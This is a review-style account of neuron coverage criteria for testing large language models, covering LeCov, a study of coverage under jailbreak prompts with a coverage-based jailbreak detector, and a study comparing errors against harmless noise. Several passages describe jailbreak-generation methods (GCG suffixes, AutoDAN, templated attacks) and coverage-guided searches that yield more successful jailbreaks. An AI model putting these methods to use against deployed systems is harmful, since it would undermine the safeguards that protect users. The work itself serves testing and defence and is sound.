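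The established methods all rely on the model's confidence. MaxP uses the highest probability in the output, and Margin uses the gap between the two highest. DeepGini computes $1-\sum_i p_i^2$ and prioritizes tests with high values. The result is 0.5 for two equally likely outcomes and 0.18 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

Xie and colleagues report mean absolute error and mean squared error, where lower is better. On Vicuna with TriviaQA, FHNC's mean absolute error averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.51 for random order. DeepGini, MaxP and Margin did worse than random order, with errors between 0.53 and 0.57, so they were weak baselines in this case. FHNC also did well on Vicuna with TruthfulQA (0.47) and NQ-Open (0.48).

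FHNC had good results on factual questions but did worse than random order on toxic text. On Vicuna with RealToxicityPrompts, all three neuron criteria, including FHNC, had errors of around 0.95, compared with roughly 0.84 for random order. KKAC did better, at about 0.8.

LeCov might not need a model's internals if its uncertainty criteria accounted for most of its success. One of these criteria, KMLC, was the best of the nine on LLaMA2-7B with TruthfulQA, with an average error of 0.41, compared with 0.48 for FHNC. It matched FHNC on Vicuna with TriviaQA. But on Vicuna with TruthfulQA its error was about 0.65, far worse than FHNC's, and on LLaMA2-7B with TriviaQA it was about 0.71, worse than random order at about 0.61. So uncertainty does not account for most of LeCov's success. Xie and colleagues advise starting with the attention and neuron criteria.

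KMLC's reversal between two models on the same questions is a problem because a tester with a new model would not know in advance which criterion to trust. The researchers regard such differences as strengths that vary with the model and dataset. Having nine criteria also makes it more likely that one of them will come first by chance. If all thirteen methods, including the four baselines, were equally good and ranked at random, a LeCov criterion would come first in 9 of 13 cases, or 69 per cent. A better test would be to choose one criterion on some datasets and then try it on others.

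### Guiding the search for new tests

Coverage can also guide the generation of tests. Guo and colleagues describe the general procedure, known as coverage-guided fuzzing, as a loop:

1. Select some initial inputs, called seeds.
2. Decide which seed to use next.
3. Change it in some way to produce new inputs.
4. Run the model on them, recording its outputs and coverage.
5. Check whether any output is a fault.
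6. Decide which new inputs to keep as seeds, and repeat until the budget runs out.

Coverage usually matters most in the last step, where an input that increases it becomes a seed even if the model handled that input correctly. Several small changes may then reveal a fault that no single change would. Coverage can also affect the second step by giving promising seeds more attempts.

Xie and colleagues compared searches guided by their criteria with one that accepted new inputs at random, and with two versions of AutoDAN. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters the most successful prompts in each round. Its designers built it to write jailbreak prompts, so trivia questions are outside its intended use.

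The outcome measure was the test success rate, the share of tests that expose a fault. On LLaMA2-7B, the LeCov criteria averaged 76 per cent across the four datasets, compared with 57 per cent for the baselines. The difference on Vicuna was much smaller, 49 against 43 per cent. IHNC had the highest rate in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset. On LLaMA2-7B with NQ-Open, it reached 86 per cent, against 70 and 66 per cent for the two versions of AutoDAN and 60 per cent for random acceptance.

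This is the strongest result for LeCov, particularly the comparison with random acceptance, which shows what choosing inputs by coverage adds. Oddly, though, the criterion that guided the search best, IHNC, had the least room to increase. If a search began with almost every neuron covered, hardly any new input could raise IHNC. A search from a few seeds would start with lower coverage, but the high score for a single category suggests that IHNC would soon approach its maximum.

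Answer length is another possible explanation. Prompts that lead to long answers give neurons more chances to become hyperactive, so a search guided by IHNC would tend to keep them. Long answers also contain more statements that could be false. To rule this out, someone would need to run the same search but keep the prompts with the longest answers, regardless of coverage.

Changing a question can also change its correct answer. If a search turns "Who wrote *Emma*?" into "Who filmed *Emma*?", "Jane Austen" is no longer right, and a checker that still uses the old answer would record a false fault. Accepting changes at random carries the same risk, but coverage guidance may increase it by favouring inputs that differ more from the originals. A success rate of 86 per cent also does not measure how many distinct mistakes the search found.

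### Later versions and independent tests

Xie and colleagues published a later version of LeCov in the *Journal of Systems and Software* in 2025. The nine criteria do not seem to have been tested independently. Zhou and colleagues, whose study appeared in the same month as LeCov's first version, examined older neuron criteria. Ren and colleagues did the same in 2026, even though their team included two of LeCov's creators, Jiayang Song and Lei Ma. Ren's team found that neuron-based guidance produced only a few per cent more adversarial examples. This effect is much smaller than LeCov's on LLaMA2-7B, but the two studies used different criteria and looked for different kinds of fault.

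Wei and colleagues mention LeCov as a set of criteria for testing truthfulness but leave it out of their jailbreak experiments. They say it works at the level of neurons, which is true of only three of its nine criteria. Guo and colleagues omit LeCov and list MNCOVER as the only coverage criterion specific to transformers, although their search ran until April 2025. They excluded preprints with fewer than ten citations, so LeCov may have had too few by then.

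## Do jailbreak prompts raise neuron coverage? A 2025 study of four models

*Investigating Coverage Criteria in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies older coverage criteria, rather than new ones like LeCov's, to language models given jailbreak prompts. Zhou and colleagues presented the final version in April 2025 at ICSE, a software engineering conference. Jailbreak prompts raised neuron coverage much more than paraphrases of ordinary questions did, at least in the attention layers. From this, the researchers concluded that NC and TKNC are relatively effective criteria for language models, but the measurements support this conclusion less well than the finding about coverage.

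### Which criteria a tester can afford

Zhou and colleagues considered thirteen criteria and ruled out eight. Six of these required running all the training data through a model, which would take too long. They were KMNC, NBC, SNAC and three versions of surprise coverage, which measures how far a test's internal outputs lie from those of the training data. The other two were neuron path coverage, which traces the chain of neurons behind a decision, and causal coverage, which works out which neurons influence which others. Both rely on methods designed for small networks. The remaining five criteria were NC, TKNC, TKNP, TFC and NLC, which Wei and colleagues later used as their baselines.

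The limits depend partly on what counts as training data. Ren and colleagues ran KMNC, NBC and SNAC on Llama-2, but they had fine-tuned it for particular tasks, and the training sets for those tasks are tiny compared with the text Meta used to train the model.

Storage can be another obstacle. In Llama-2-7B, a token's hidden state has 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. At four bytes per number that is about half a megabyte per token, so 8,000 queries of 100 tokens each would take about 420 gigabytes. Keeping only the last token of each query reduces this to roughly 4 gigabytes.

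Some criteria also need a lot of memory for the score itself. NLC's covariance matrices have an entry for every pair of neurons in a layer, so the memory they need grows with the square of the layer's width, as Ren and colleagues point out. For 32 layers of 4,096 neurons, the number of entries is

$$32\times 4{,}096^2 = 536{,}870{,}912$$

or about 537 million. At four bytes each they take up 2.1 gigabytes, which a single graphics card can hold. NC needs only 131,072 yes-or-no values for the same neurons. The choice of neurons matters here too. The inner layer of Llama-2-7B's feed-forward network has 11,008 units per block, and covariance matrices for those would need about 3.9 billion entries.

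### A first look at the hidden states

Before measuring coverage, Zhou and colleagues checked whether hidden states differ between kinds of prompt. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 200 ordinary questions, 200 paraphrases of those questions, 200 harmful requests that the model should refuse, and 200 attacks. The attacks were harmful requests with a suffix found by GCG, an automated search for strings that make a model comply.

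According to the study's web page, *Cluster Analysis Experiment*, the researchers took the last token's hidden state, put its numbers on a common scale, compressed them with principal component analysis and grouped the results with k-means, which assigns each point to the group with the nearest average.

Ordinary questions and their paraphrases stayed in one group throughout the network. Refused requests and attacks were together at block 4 but had separated by block 31, the last one. This is good evidence that the hidden states carry information about the model's behaviour, though it isn't very surprising at that depth. The last block feeds directly into the choice of the first word, so prompts that lead to "Sorry" and prompts that lead to "Sure" should have different hidden states there. Coverage is a much cruder summary of the same numbers and might lose the distinction.

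### Seven test suites

The main experiment used four open models of very different sizes: OPT-125M, Llama-2-7B-Chat, Pythia-12B and Gemma-2-27B-it. Only Llama-2 and Gemma-2 had been through safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests.

The base suite had 1,500 ordinary queries from Alpaca-GPT4, a collection of everyday instructions and questions. Zhou and colleagues made six variants of it by adding 500 other prompts or by substituting them for 500 of the ordinary ones. The other prompts were of three kinds:

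- paraphrases of ordinary queries, which GPT-4 wrote and the researchers checked by hand ("Name the capital city of France" for "What is the capital of France?")
- harmful requests in plain words, from a dataset called JailBreakV-28k
- attack queries from the same dataset, which put such requests into templates meant to get round a model's refusal

They then set three requirements for a good criterion. Coverage should rise very little when a tester adds paraphrases, since these only repeat what the suite already tests. It should rise clearly when the tester adds attacks. The criterion should also behave similarly on different models.

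The substitutions matter as much as the additions. They keep the suite at 1,500 queries, so they show whether attacks contribute more than ordinary queries do. The additions alone can't show this, because no variant adds 500 new ordinary questions for comparison.

### The scores

Zhou and colleagues measured coverage at the last token of each query and reported the changes relative to the base suite. A rise of 18.87 per cent in Llama-2's attention layers, for example, takes NC from 51 per cent to about 61. Averaging their figures over the four models gives these changes:

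| | Attention: paraphrases added | Attention: attacks added | Attention: attacks substituted | Feed-forward: paraphrases added | Feed-forward: attacks added | Feed-forward: attacks substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC | +3.2% | +15.2% | +10.7% | +0.9% | +3.0% | −0.5% |
| TKNC | +7.5% | +17.4% | +5.6% | +6.4% | +15.2% | +0.8% |
| TKNP | +33.0% | +33.0% | −0.3% | +28.0% | +48.8% | +14.1% |
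| TFC | +24.1% | +45.9% | +15.9% | +20.7% | +35.7% | +0.6% |
| NLC | +2.8% | +44.0% | +41.0% | +2.3% | +3.9% | +1.5% |

In the attention layers, NC rose by 3.16 per cent with paraphrases and 15.23 per cent with attacks. It also rose by 10.7 per cent when attacks replaced ordinary queries, so the size of the suite does not explain the effect. The attack prompts activated neurons that 500 ordinary queries had not.

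In the feed-forward layers, by contrast, adding attacks raised NC by only 2.96 per cent, and replacing ordinary queries with attacks lowered it slightly. By this measure, jailbreak prompts cover no more of these layers than ordinary queries do. Saturation partly explains why the rise was so small, since the base suite already covered 93 per cent of Pythia's feed-forward neurons. But it does not explain the result for Gemma-2, where coverage began at 52 per cent and rose by just 1.54 per cent.

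The TKNP score was little more than a count of the tests, as it had been with photographs. The 1,500 ordinary queries produced 1,500 patterns in the attention layers of both OPT and Llama-2, 1,498 in Gemma-2 and 1,474 in Pythia. Zhou and colleagues had set k to 1 to make the criterion as coarse as possible, but adding 500 paraphrases still raised the score by a third, and so did adding 500 attacks.

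The plain harmful requests show this even more clearly. Adding 500 of them raised TKNP by 24.67 per cent on both OPT and Llama-2, or 370 new patterns each. Two such different models would hardly produce the same increase by chance. The most likely explanation is that only 370 of the 500 requests were distinct and that TKNP was counting distinct texts, which a tester can do without looking inside the model.

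TKNP did better on Llama-2's feed-forward layers, where the base suite produced only 533 patterns. Adding 500 paraphrases produced about 113 more patterns, and adding 500 attacks produced about 483 more. But the same setting left the score close to its maximum on Gemma-2, so a tester could not rely on that setting for a new model. TFC had a similar problem on Gemma-2, where it formed about 65,000 clusters across 46 blocks of attention layers, or about 1,400 per block for 1,500 queries.

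NLC's average of 44 per cent is mostly due to one small model. Attacks raised its attention score by 108.73 per cent on OPT but only 5.07 per cent on Llama-2. It also failed to register the loss of variety when paraphrases replaced ordinary queries, and rose by 0.73 per cent. NC fell by 4.04 per cent and TKNC by 5.60 per cent, as Zhou and colleagues had predicted. (The prediction makes sense only if the paraphrases repeat questions that stayed in the suite, which the description of the suites leaves unclear.)

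Zhou and colleagues judged NC and TKNC the best of the five because both met all three requirements. But NC was only relatively stable across models, as its rise with attacks ranged from 7.94 per cent on OPT to 24.07 per cent on Pythia. The researchers also tuned each model's threshold for the best performance, which may explain some of the agreement between models.

### Layers, blocks and tokens

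To compare parts of a network, Zhou and colleagues defined relative coverage growth (RCG). Write $C_{\text{base}}$ for the coverage of the 1,500 ordinary queries, $C_{\text{attack}}$ for the coverage with 500 attacks added, and $C_{\text{para}}$ for the coverage with 500 paraphrases added. Then

$$\mathrm{RCG}=\max\left(\frac{C_{\text{attack}}-C_{\text{para}}}{C_{\text{base}}},\ 0\right)$$

In Llama-2's attention layers, NC rose by 18.87 per cent with attacks and 3.20 per cent with paraphrases. Its RCG is the difference, 15.67 per cent. A high RCG means that coverage rises a lot with attacks and little with paraphrases. RCG cannot go below zero, so it hides cases where paraphrases raise coverage more than attacks do, as happened with TFC in Pythia's feed-forward layers.

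| RCG | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-12B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, attention | 6.00% | 15.67% | 19.28% | 7.35% |
| NC, feed-forward | 4.29% | 2.16% | 0.76% | 0.89% |
| TKNC, attention | 6.10% | 11.65% | 10.46% | 11.32% |
| TKNC, feed-forward | 3.43% | 21.09% | 6.99% | 3.67% |

Attention layers did better than feed-forward layers in seven of the eight comparisons; the exception was TKNC on Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues suggest that attention captures relations across the whole input, while the feed-forward part works on local features. That is plausible for a measurement at the last token, because attention is the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. The NC threshold may also have contributed. It was the same for both kinds of layer in each model, although their typical activations differ, and a threshold that separates prompts well in one kind may be too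 low in the other.

NC separated attacks from paraphrases best in blocks 1 to 8 of OPT's 12, 5 to 21 of Llama-2's 32, 23 to 33 of Pythia's 36 and 5 to 30 of Gemma-2's 46. Zhou and colleagues call these intermediate layers, but Pythia's range is close to the end of the network and OPT's is close to the start. A tester who wanted to save computation by measuring only the useful blocks would need a set of attacks to find those blocks in each model. TKNC varied less with depth and was slightly better in the early blocks.

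Zhou and colleagues also had each model generate an answer, always taking the most probable next token, and measured coverage at ten consecutive positions starting from the last token of the query. In the three larger models, RCG fell as the answer got longer. They recommend measuring at the last token of the query, which also requires the least computation.

This casts some doubt on coverage as a sign of faults. The fault here is a harmful answer, but the difference in coverage between suites is greatest before the answer starts and shrinks once it begins. This would be expected if coverage responded mainly to the prompt's wording. It isn't proof, because ten positions may be too few for an answer to reach its harmful part.

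### The attack or its template

An attack query asks for something harmful, is often much longer than an ordinary query, and wraps the request in a template, such as a set of special instructions. If the attack works, the model also behaves differently. Any of these differences could activate new neurons.

The attack queries are built from requests like the plain harmful ones, so comparing the two helps separate the effect of the harmful subject from that of the template. Adding the plain requests raised NC in the attention layers by an average of 6.2 per cent, compared with 15.2 per cent for the attacks. The comparison is inexact because the plain requests seem to include about 130 repeats, but it suggests that the harmful subject accounts for less than half of the rise from the attacks and the template for much of the rest, through either its wording or what it makes the model do.

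Zhou and colleagues mention that attack queries often use "unusual templates, instructions, or more diverse outputs", which fits the figures better than their other two explanations for the difference in coverage. They propose that safety-trained models have neurons for refusing, which attacks bypass. But Pythia was never trained to refuse, so a jailbreak template has nothing to bypass, and Pythia had the largest rise of the four models. The researchers noticed that the effect persisted in models without safety training, and they suggest that harmful subjects activate neurons of their own. However, plain harmful requests raised Pythia's NC by only 7.54 per cent, against 24.07 per cent for attacks.

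A direct test would put harmless requests, such as one for a bread recipe, into the same templates, keeping the prompts nearly the same length. If coverage again rose by about 15 per cent, the templates would explain the result. If it rose by only 3 or 4 per cent, coverage would depend on something about the harmful request or the model's compliance with it. Zhou and colleagues included no such control. They also describe the suites without mentioning any check that the attacks succeeded, so the safety-trained models may have refused many of the 500 attack queries.

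Later work makes it more likely that coverage rises simply because the added inputs are unfamiliar, whether or not they are harmful. Ren and colleagues compared errors with harmless noise and found almost the same rise in coverage. Wei and colleagues found that adding harmless prompts to a suite of harmful ones also raised the average of the five neuron scores. In Zhou's experiment, the base suite was entirely harmless, so the attacks were the unfamiliar inputs.

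It has some value for a coverage criterion to be sensitive to unfamiliar prompts. If adding a jailbreak prompt to a suite of everyday questions raises the score, the tester learns that the suite was missing something, but only after supplying that prompt. On Llama-2, the suite with 500 attacks reached an NC of about 61 per cent in the attention layers. The experiment does not show whether that coverage is adequate, or whether a suite with ten kinds of attack would score higher than an equally large suite with only one kind. To judge adequacy, researchers would have to vary the range of attacks and count the distinct faults that each suite exposed.

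### Coverage as a detector

Recognising unusual prompts can also be useful outside testing, for example to block attacks before a model answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a small neural network to classify prompts as ordinary or attacks. Its input is the number of active neurons in the attention layer of each block, which gives 12 numbers per prompt for OPT-125M. These counts use the same threshold as NC but describe a single prompt rather than a test suite.

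The researchers trained the detector on 2,500 ordinary queries and 2,500 attacks from JailBreakV-28k, leaving out attacks made with GCG. They tested it on held-out prompts from both sources, harmless questions from TruthfulQA, and attacks made by three other methods. Accuracy averaged 95.23 per cent on OPT, 93.92 on Llama-2 and 91.69 on Pythia, and 93.61 per cent overall. The first version of the study reported 96.33 per cent.

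The detector learned more than the wording of its training templates. It caught 77 to 88.5 per cent of the GCG attacks, a type it had not seen, and at least 93.5 per cent of those made by the other two methods. It also did far better than a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. That filter rarely flagged ordinary queries, but it caught at most about 10 per cent of the JailBreakV attacks because their templates are fluent English.

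The detector did less well on harmless prompts. It wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions on OPT, 8.6 per cent on Llama-2 and 17.9 per cent on Pythia. On Llama-2, a simpler detector based on the groups from the clustering experiment classified every TruthfulQA question as an attack. These questions have no jailbreak template, but they differ from the Alpaca queries on which the researchers had trained both detectors. It would be useful to know how often the main detector flags elaborate but harmless role-play prompts, which many people write for fun.

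False alarms matter more in real use than in the average, because four of the six test sets in the average were attacks, while most real prompts are not. Suppose a service built on Llama-2 receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are attacks. At the rates for Alpaca and JailBreakV, the detector would catch 97 attacks and wrongly flag about 436 ordinary prompts, so roughly four in five alarms would be false.

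Zhou and colleagues also report a preliminary experiment on Llama-2 in which coverage-guided selection of rewritten prompts produced more successful jailbreaks than random selection.

Finally, Zhou and colleagues used coverage to prioritise tests. They set a threshold at the average increase in coverage from a single paraphrase, and treated prompts below it as redundant and prompts above it as worth running. With 500 paraphrases and 500 attacks, this sorted 84.6 per cent of prompts correctly on OPT, 90.6 per cent on Llama-2 and 83.6 per cent on Pythia. The task was fairly easy, because the paraphrases repeated questions already in the suite and the threshold seems to come from the same 500 paraphrases. Deciding which of many attacks to run first is harder, and the experiment did not rank attacks by whether they worked. On OPT, the method discarded 112 of the 500 attacks as redundant, and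 the researchers did not check whether any of those exposed a fault that the others missed.

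## Errors against harmless noise: a 2026 test of seven criteria

Zhou and colleagues could not tell whether coverage rose because their jailbreak prompts exposed faults or because the prompts were unlike the rest of the suite. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren and colleagues used a control to separate these explanations. They altered ordinary texts in two ways, one that left the model's answer right and one that made it wrong, and compared the effects on coverage. The difference was very small for most of their seven criteria, although coverage did respond to how varied a test suite was.

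### Three suites of 5,000 texts

Ren and colleagues used encoders such as BERT, decoders such as Llama-2, and T5, which has an encoder to read the input and a decoder to write the output. They fine-tuned the models to classify news stories, film reviews and two kinds of sentence pair. They also tested Llama-2 and T5 on translation and summarisation.

For classification, the first suite had 5,000 texts that the model labelled correctly, with equal numbers from each class. The second had the same texts with small changes to characters or words that did not change the model's answer. For the third, attack programs altered the texts until the model got them wrong. DeepWordBug changes characters, TextFooler replaces words and TextBugger does both. In one example, the model correctly judged that two questions had different meanings. It still did so when "How" became "Htow", but changing "medicine"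 to "medicwne" made it judge the questions equivalent.

Ren and colleagues measured the coverage of the original suite, then added either the harmless noise or the errors. Both enlarged suites had 10,000 texts, so their size can't explain a difference between them.

The control is imperfect because an attack program may change a text more than the noise does. The program targets the words that matter most and keeps going until the model fails. The researchers used similar kinds of change in both suites but did not report matching the number of changed words. Any mismatch would probably exaggerate the effect of errors, however, which makes a small difference more convincing.

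*Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021), which introduced NLC, had used a similar control for image networks. It added adversarial perturbations to 1,000 images without changing the network's predictions. Kim and colleagues recount that only NLC gave this suite a lower score than 10,000 ordinary test images, as NLC's designers thought a good criterion should.

Ren and colleagues call their work "the first systematic evaluation" of neuron coverage on transformer language models, which is hard to accept given Zhou and colleagues' 2024 study. They cite neither that study nor LeCov, by Xie and colleagues. Their noise control does seem to be new for these models.

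### Running the expensive criteria

Ren and colleagues could run criteria that Zhou and colleagues had ruled out, partly because the fine-tuning datasets were small. For the classification tasks, they ranged from 25,000 film reviews to 550,000 sentence pairs. Ren and colleagues also averaged each neuron's output over all the tokens in a text, which left one number per neuron.

The scores suggest that the neuron ranges came from even fewer texts. If training and test texts come from the same source, each is equally likely to produce a neuron's highest output. With $n$ test texts and $N$ training texts, the expected score is therefore

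$$\mathrm{SNAC}\approx\frac{n}{n+N}$$

For 5,000 test texts, this gives 17 per cent with 25,000 training texts and 0.9 per cent with 550,000. The measured scores were 45 per cent on Llama-2 and 50 per cent on BERT and T5, about as expected if the ranges came from 5,000 or 6,000 texts. A difference between the training and test data could also raise the score, but it would have to be large. Ren and colleagues mention using samples of 1,000 and 5,000 when they discuss the data needed to set such ranges and the size of test suites. This fits the smaller estimate.

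Causality-aware coverage, which Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *CC*, proposed for image networks, counts connections between neurons. The network is treated as a graph with possible connections between neighbouring layers, and a connection counts as covered if the test data show that one neuron affects the other:

$$\mathrm{CC}=\frac{|E\cap\hat E|}{|E|}$$

Here $E$ is the set of connections in the network and $\hat E$ is the set recovered from the tests.

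The difficulty is that two neurons can vary together because both depend on something else. Suppose neuron $y$ receives input from $x$, $v_1$ and $v_2$. To check the connection from $x$ to $y$, the method reduces the influence of the other inputs according to how closely they vary with $x$:

$$\alpha_i=\frac{|\mathrm{cov}(v_i,x)|}{\sum_j|\mathrm{cov}(v_j,x)|},\qquad v'_i=(1-\alpha_i)\,v_i$$

If the covariances of $v_1$ and $v_2$ with $x$ are 3 and 1, then $\alpha_1$ is 0.75 and $\alpha_2$ is 0.25. The method multiplies $v_1$ by 0.25 and $v_2$ by 0.75, recalculates $y$, and tests whether the result still depends on $x$. If it does, the connection is covered.

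Checking every connection in a large model would take too long, so Ren and colleagues used three layers, a number that earlier work had found sufficient. The original suites scored only 1.7 per cent on Llama-2, 2.7 per cent on BERT and 1.9 per cent on T5.

The 2026 test left out top-k coverage (TKNC) because of the computation it requires, even though Zhou and colleagues had rated it one of the two best criteria. Most of that computation goes into sorting each layer's neurons, and it grows more slowly with the layer's width than the computation for NLC's covariance matrix. Without TKNC, NC and NLC are the only criteria that both studies tested.

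### How much errors add

Some settings could not detect anything because coverage was already at its maximum. At a threshold of 0.25, BERT's original suite had an NC of 1.000. At 0.75, its NC was 0.830, and adding errors raised it to between 0.852 and 0.864, depending on the attack.

The table shows the average rise in percentage points after adding each set of 5,000 altered texts:

| | Decoders: noise | Decoders: errors | Encoders: noise | Encoders: errors | Encoder-decoder: noise | Encoder-decoder: errors |
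|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC, threshold 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| KMNC, 100 sections | 3.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| NBC | 21.6 | 22.1 | 19.3 | 19.8 | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| SNAC | 21.8 | 22.6 | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 20.9 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

For decoders, adding harmless noise (typing mistakes and word changes) raised SNAC coverage by 0.218, almost as much as the 0.226 rise from adding errors. Without the noise result, the rise with errors might have suggested that SNAC was good at detecting faults.

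Much of the rise might have occurred without altering any texts. If the ranges came from 5,000 training texts, then by the formula above, 5,000 more ordinary texts would raise SNAC from 50 to 67 per cent. Ren and colleagues did not include a suite with 5,000 more unaltered texts, so their experiment separates errors from noise but cannot show how much of the rise with noise came from enlarging the suite.

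The paper gives two figures for how much more errors raise coverage than harmless noise does. The first, 0.28 percentage points, is an average over 33 cases (eleven settings of the criteria for each of the three kinds of model). It is based on total rises of 2.849 for errors and 2.757 for noise, but the rises in the published table add up to 1.596 and 1.520, which gives an average difference of 0.23 points. The second figure, 0.32 per cent, appears in the abstract and the main finding with no calculation to support it. All three figures are tiny, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion.

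An average over such different criteria is not very informative, though. It includes settings where coverage was already saturated and could not rise, and it gives a point of SNAC the same weight as a point of causality-aware coverage, although SNAC scores are far higher. At a threshold of 0.75, errors raised the decoders' NC by more than twice as much as noise did. Errors also raised the decoders' causality-aware coverage by 0.6 points, compared with 0.1 for noise. These are the best results for coverage in the experiment, but neither difference was nearly as large on encoders or T5.

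### Significant but too small to use

Ren and colleagues repeated the measurements on five subsamples and used paired t-tests to check whether errors reliably added more than noise. A paired test first takes the difference between the two rises in each subsample. With $\bar d$ for the average of the five differences and $s_d$ for their standard deviation,

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt5}$$

Suppose the differences are 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9 points. They vary so little that $t$ is about 25, and a result this consistent would be very unlikely if errors and noise had the same effect. If every difference were ten times smaller, $t$ would stay the same, because the test measures how consistent the differences are and doesn't measure whether they are big enough to matter.

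The researchers ran no test in seven of the 33 cases because coverage was saturated. Errors added significantly more coverage than noise in 16 of the other 26 ($p<0.05$). For SNAC on decoders, $p$ was 0.019. The published values have at least one problem. On T5, NBC rose less with errors than with noise, so a test of whether errors added more should give a $p$ above 0.5, but the table has 0.064.

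A tester could not use the SNAC difference even if it were perfectly reliable. The experimenters knew which texts were errors and could compare two matched suites, but a tester usually has one suite and wants to know what it contains. If SNAC rises by 22 points, the new texts could all be errors or all be harmless. The choice of attack also affects SNAC much more than whether the texts are errors or noise. On Llama-2, SNAC reached 62.0 per cent with errors from TextFooler and 68.0 per cent with errors from DeepWordBug, a gap of 6 points, compared with 0.8 between errors and noise.

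A coverage criterion also may not need to respond specially to errors. Line coverage doesn't, as the parcel weighing exactly 10 shows. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, and that inputs close to a model's decision boundary can be useful even when the model gets them right. In their experiment on image networks, they made 101 faulty versions of a model and counted how many each test suite exposed. The ordinary test images exposed 44, and the same images, perturbed without changing the model's predictions, exposed 46.

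So the noise result is strong evidence against treating a rise in coverage as a sign of new faults, but weaker evidence against using coverage to measure how thoroughly a test suite exercises the model.

### Averaged tokens and older models

Averaging over tokens may explain part of the small difference. Suppose a text has 40 tokens and a neuron's output is 4 at a misspelt word and 0.1 everywhere else. Its average is about 0.2, so the neuron doesn't count as covered at a threshold of 0.25, despite its strong response to the error. Attention can spread the effect of a misspelling to other tokens, but the average may still hide a large change at only a few tokens. Zhou and colleagues avoided averaging by measuring at the last token, although this could miss activity earlier in the prompt.

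Ren and colleagues defend averaging, saying it reduces noise and lets them compare different kinds of transformer. They did not compare it with other choices in these experiments, and they suggest studying particular tokens and layers in future work. They counted the outputs of attention and feed-forward modules as neurons but left out the queries, keys and values inside attention, where they now propose looking for signals that separate errors from harmless noise.

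The models are another reason for caution. BERT dates from 2018, and even Llama-2, from 2023, is old for a chatbot. Llama-2 was also fine-tuned to choose between a few labels, which makes it quite different from a model that answers open-ended requests. The translation and summarisation experiments ease this second concern a little, because coverage responded to altered inputs in those generation tasks too. Adding attacked texts raised SNAC on Llama-2 from 38.9 to between 51.7 and 54.5 per cent.

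Ren and colleagues also conclude that the criteria work about equally well in models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters. But their three main models differ in architecture as well as size, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. The attacks were typing mistakes and word substitutions. They leave prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a model's input, to later work.

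### Why NLC can fall

Adding errors lowered NLC in every classification and generation experiment. On Llama-2's classification tasks, for example, it fell from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. For one neuron with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ over $n$ tests, a new output $x$ lowers the variance, on which NLC depends, whenever

$$|x-\mu|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{n+1}{n}}$$

(Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which makes almost no difference with thousands of tests.) In a large suite, adding any test within about one standard deviation of the mean therefore lowers the variance. If the outputs follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of ordinary tests will lower it. A tester who kept adding reasonable tests could therefore see the score fall repeatedly.

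NLC+ is the version that accepts only tests that raise the score, so its result depends on the order of the tests. On Llama-2, NLC+ was 0.557 for 2,500 texts from one class and 0.551 for 5,000 texts from that class. The larger suite could not have scored lower if it had started with the same 2,500 texts in the same order.

Summing NLC over layers also lets one layer dominate a score meant to describe the whole network. Kim and colleagues found that the last layer supplied more than 89 per cent of the score in their image networks, and they recommend reporting each layer separately.

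### Coverage and the variety of a suite

The results for variety are much better. Ren and colleagues took a small subset of the original texts (100 or 500; the description has both numbers) and made slightly altered copies until they had 5,000 texts. They also made a larger suite the same way. They expected the original 5,000 texts to have the highest coverage, followed by the larger suite and then the smaller one.

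By the paper's count, this order held in 26 of 33 classification configurations, but one of the 26 is a mistake, because NLC+ on T5 scored 0.479 for the original suite and 0.481 for the larger suite of copies. The order also held in 18 of 22 generation configurations. SNAC followed it throughout, and on Llama-2's classification tasks it scored 45.1 per cent for the original texts, 36.4 for the larger suite of copies and 26.5 for the smaller one.

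The comparison between the original suite and the larger suite of copies is the most useful because the original scored higher with fewer texts, which shows that the score reflects more than the number of tests. It also helps interpret the noise result, because small changes to a few texts add much less coverage than a wide range of different texts.

Kim and colleagues dispute the expected order, which comes from the earlier work on NLC. They argue that copies can activate a network in varied ways even when a person sees near-duplicates. In their test on small photographs, noisy copies of 100 randomly chosen images produced an overall pattern of activations quite close to that of the full suite. For copies of 100 images from a single cluster, the difference from the full suite was nearly 200 times as large. The choice of originals therefore matters a great deal, and Ren's experiment used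 random subsets. Still, most people would call 5,000 different texts more varied than thousands of copies of a few hundred, and most of the criteria ranked them that way.

The second diversity experiment tested whether coverage reflects the balance of classes, which Ren and colleagues call sample fairness. They compared 2,500 texts from one class, 5,000 from the same class, and 5,000 split equally between two classes. Coverage rose from each suite to the next, as expected, in 30 of 33 configurations. On Llama-2, SNAC rose from 29.1 to 32.7 per cent when the number of texts doubled, and to 45.1 per cent when half of the 5,000 texts came from a second class.

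This is better evidence than LeCov's experiment with label categories, because the last two suites are the same size. However, the published two-class scores may not come from a separate two-class suite in every task. Most of them match the original suite's scores to three decimal places, even though two of the four classification tasks have more than two classes.

Ren and colleagues suggest using coverage to choose a balanced set of texts when there is only money to label some of them. That seems sensible, since the classes are unknown until someone labels the texts. If the texts already have labels, a tester can count the classes instead. The method may work less well for a chatbot, because fine-tuning teaches a classifier to separate the classes that the experiment compares. Open-ended prompts have no such fixed classes.

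### Guiding the search

The last experiment used coverage to guide test generation. Starting with 1,000 texts, the search replaced words with synonyms, changed tenses or repeated words until it had made 10,000 new texts. As usual in coverage-guided fuzzing, harmless texts that raised coverage went back into the queue to be changed again. The generation tasks used BLEU, which measures how much a translation or summary overlaps with a reference text, so a larger fall in BLEU means worse output.

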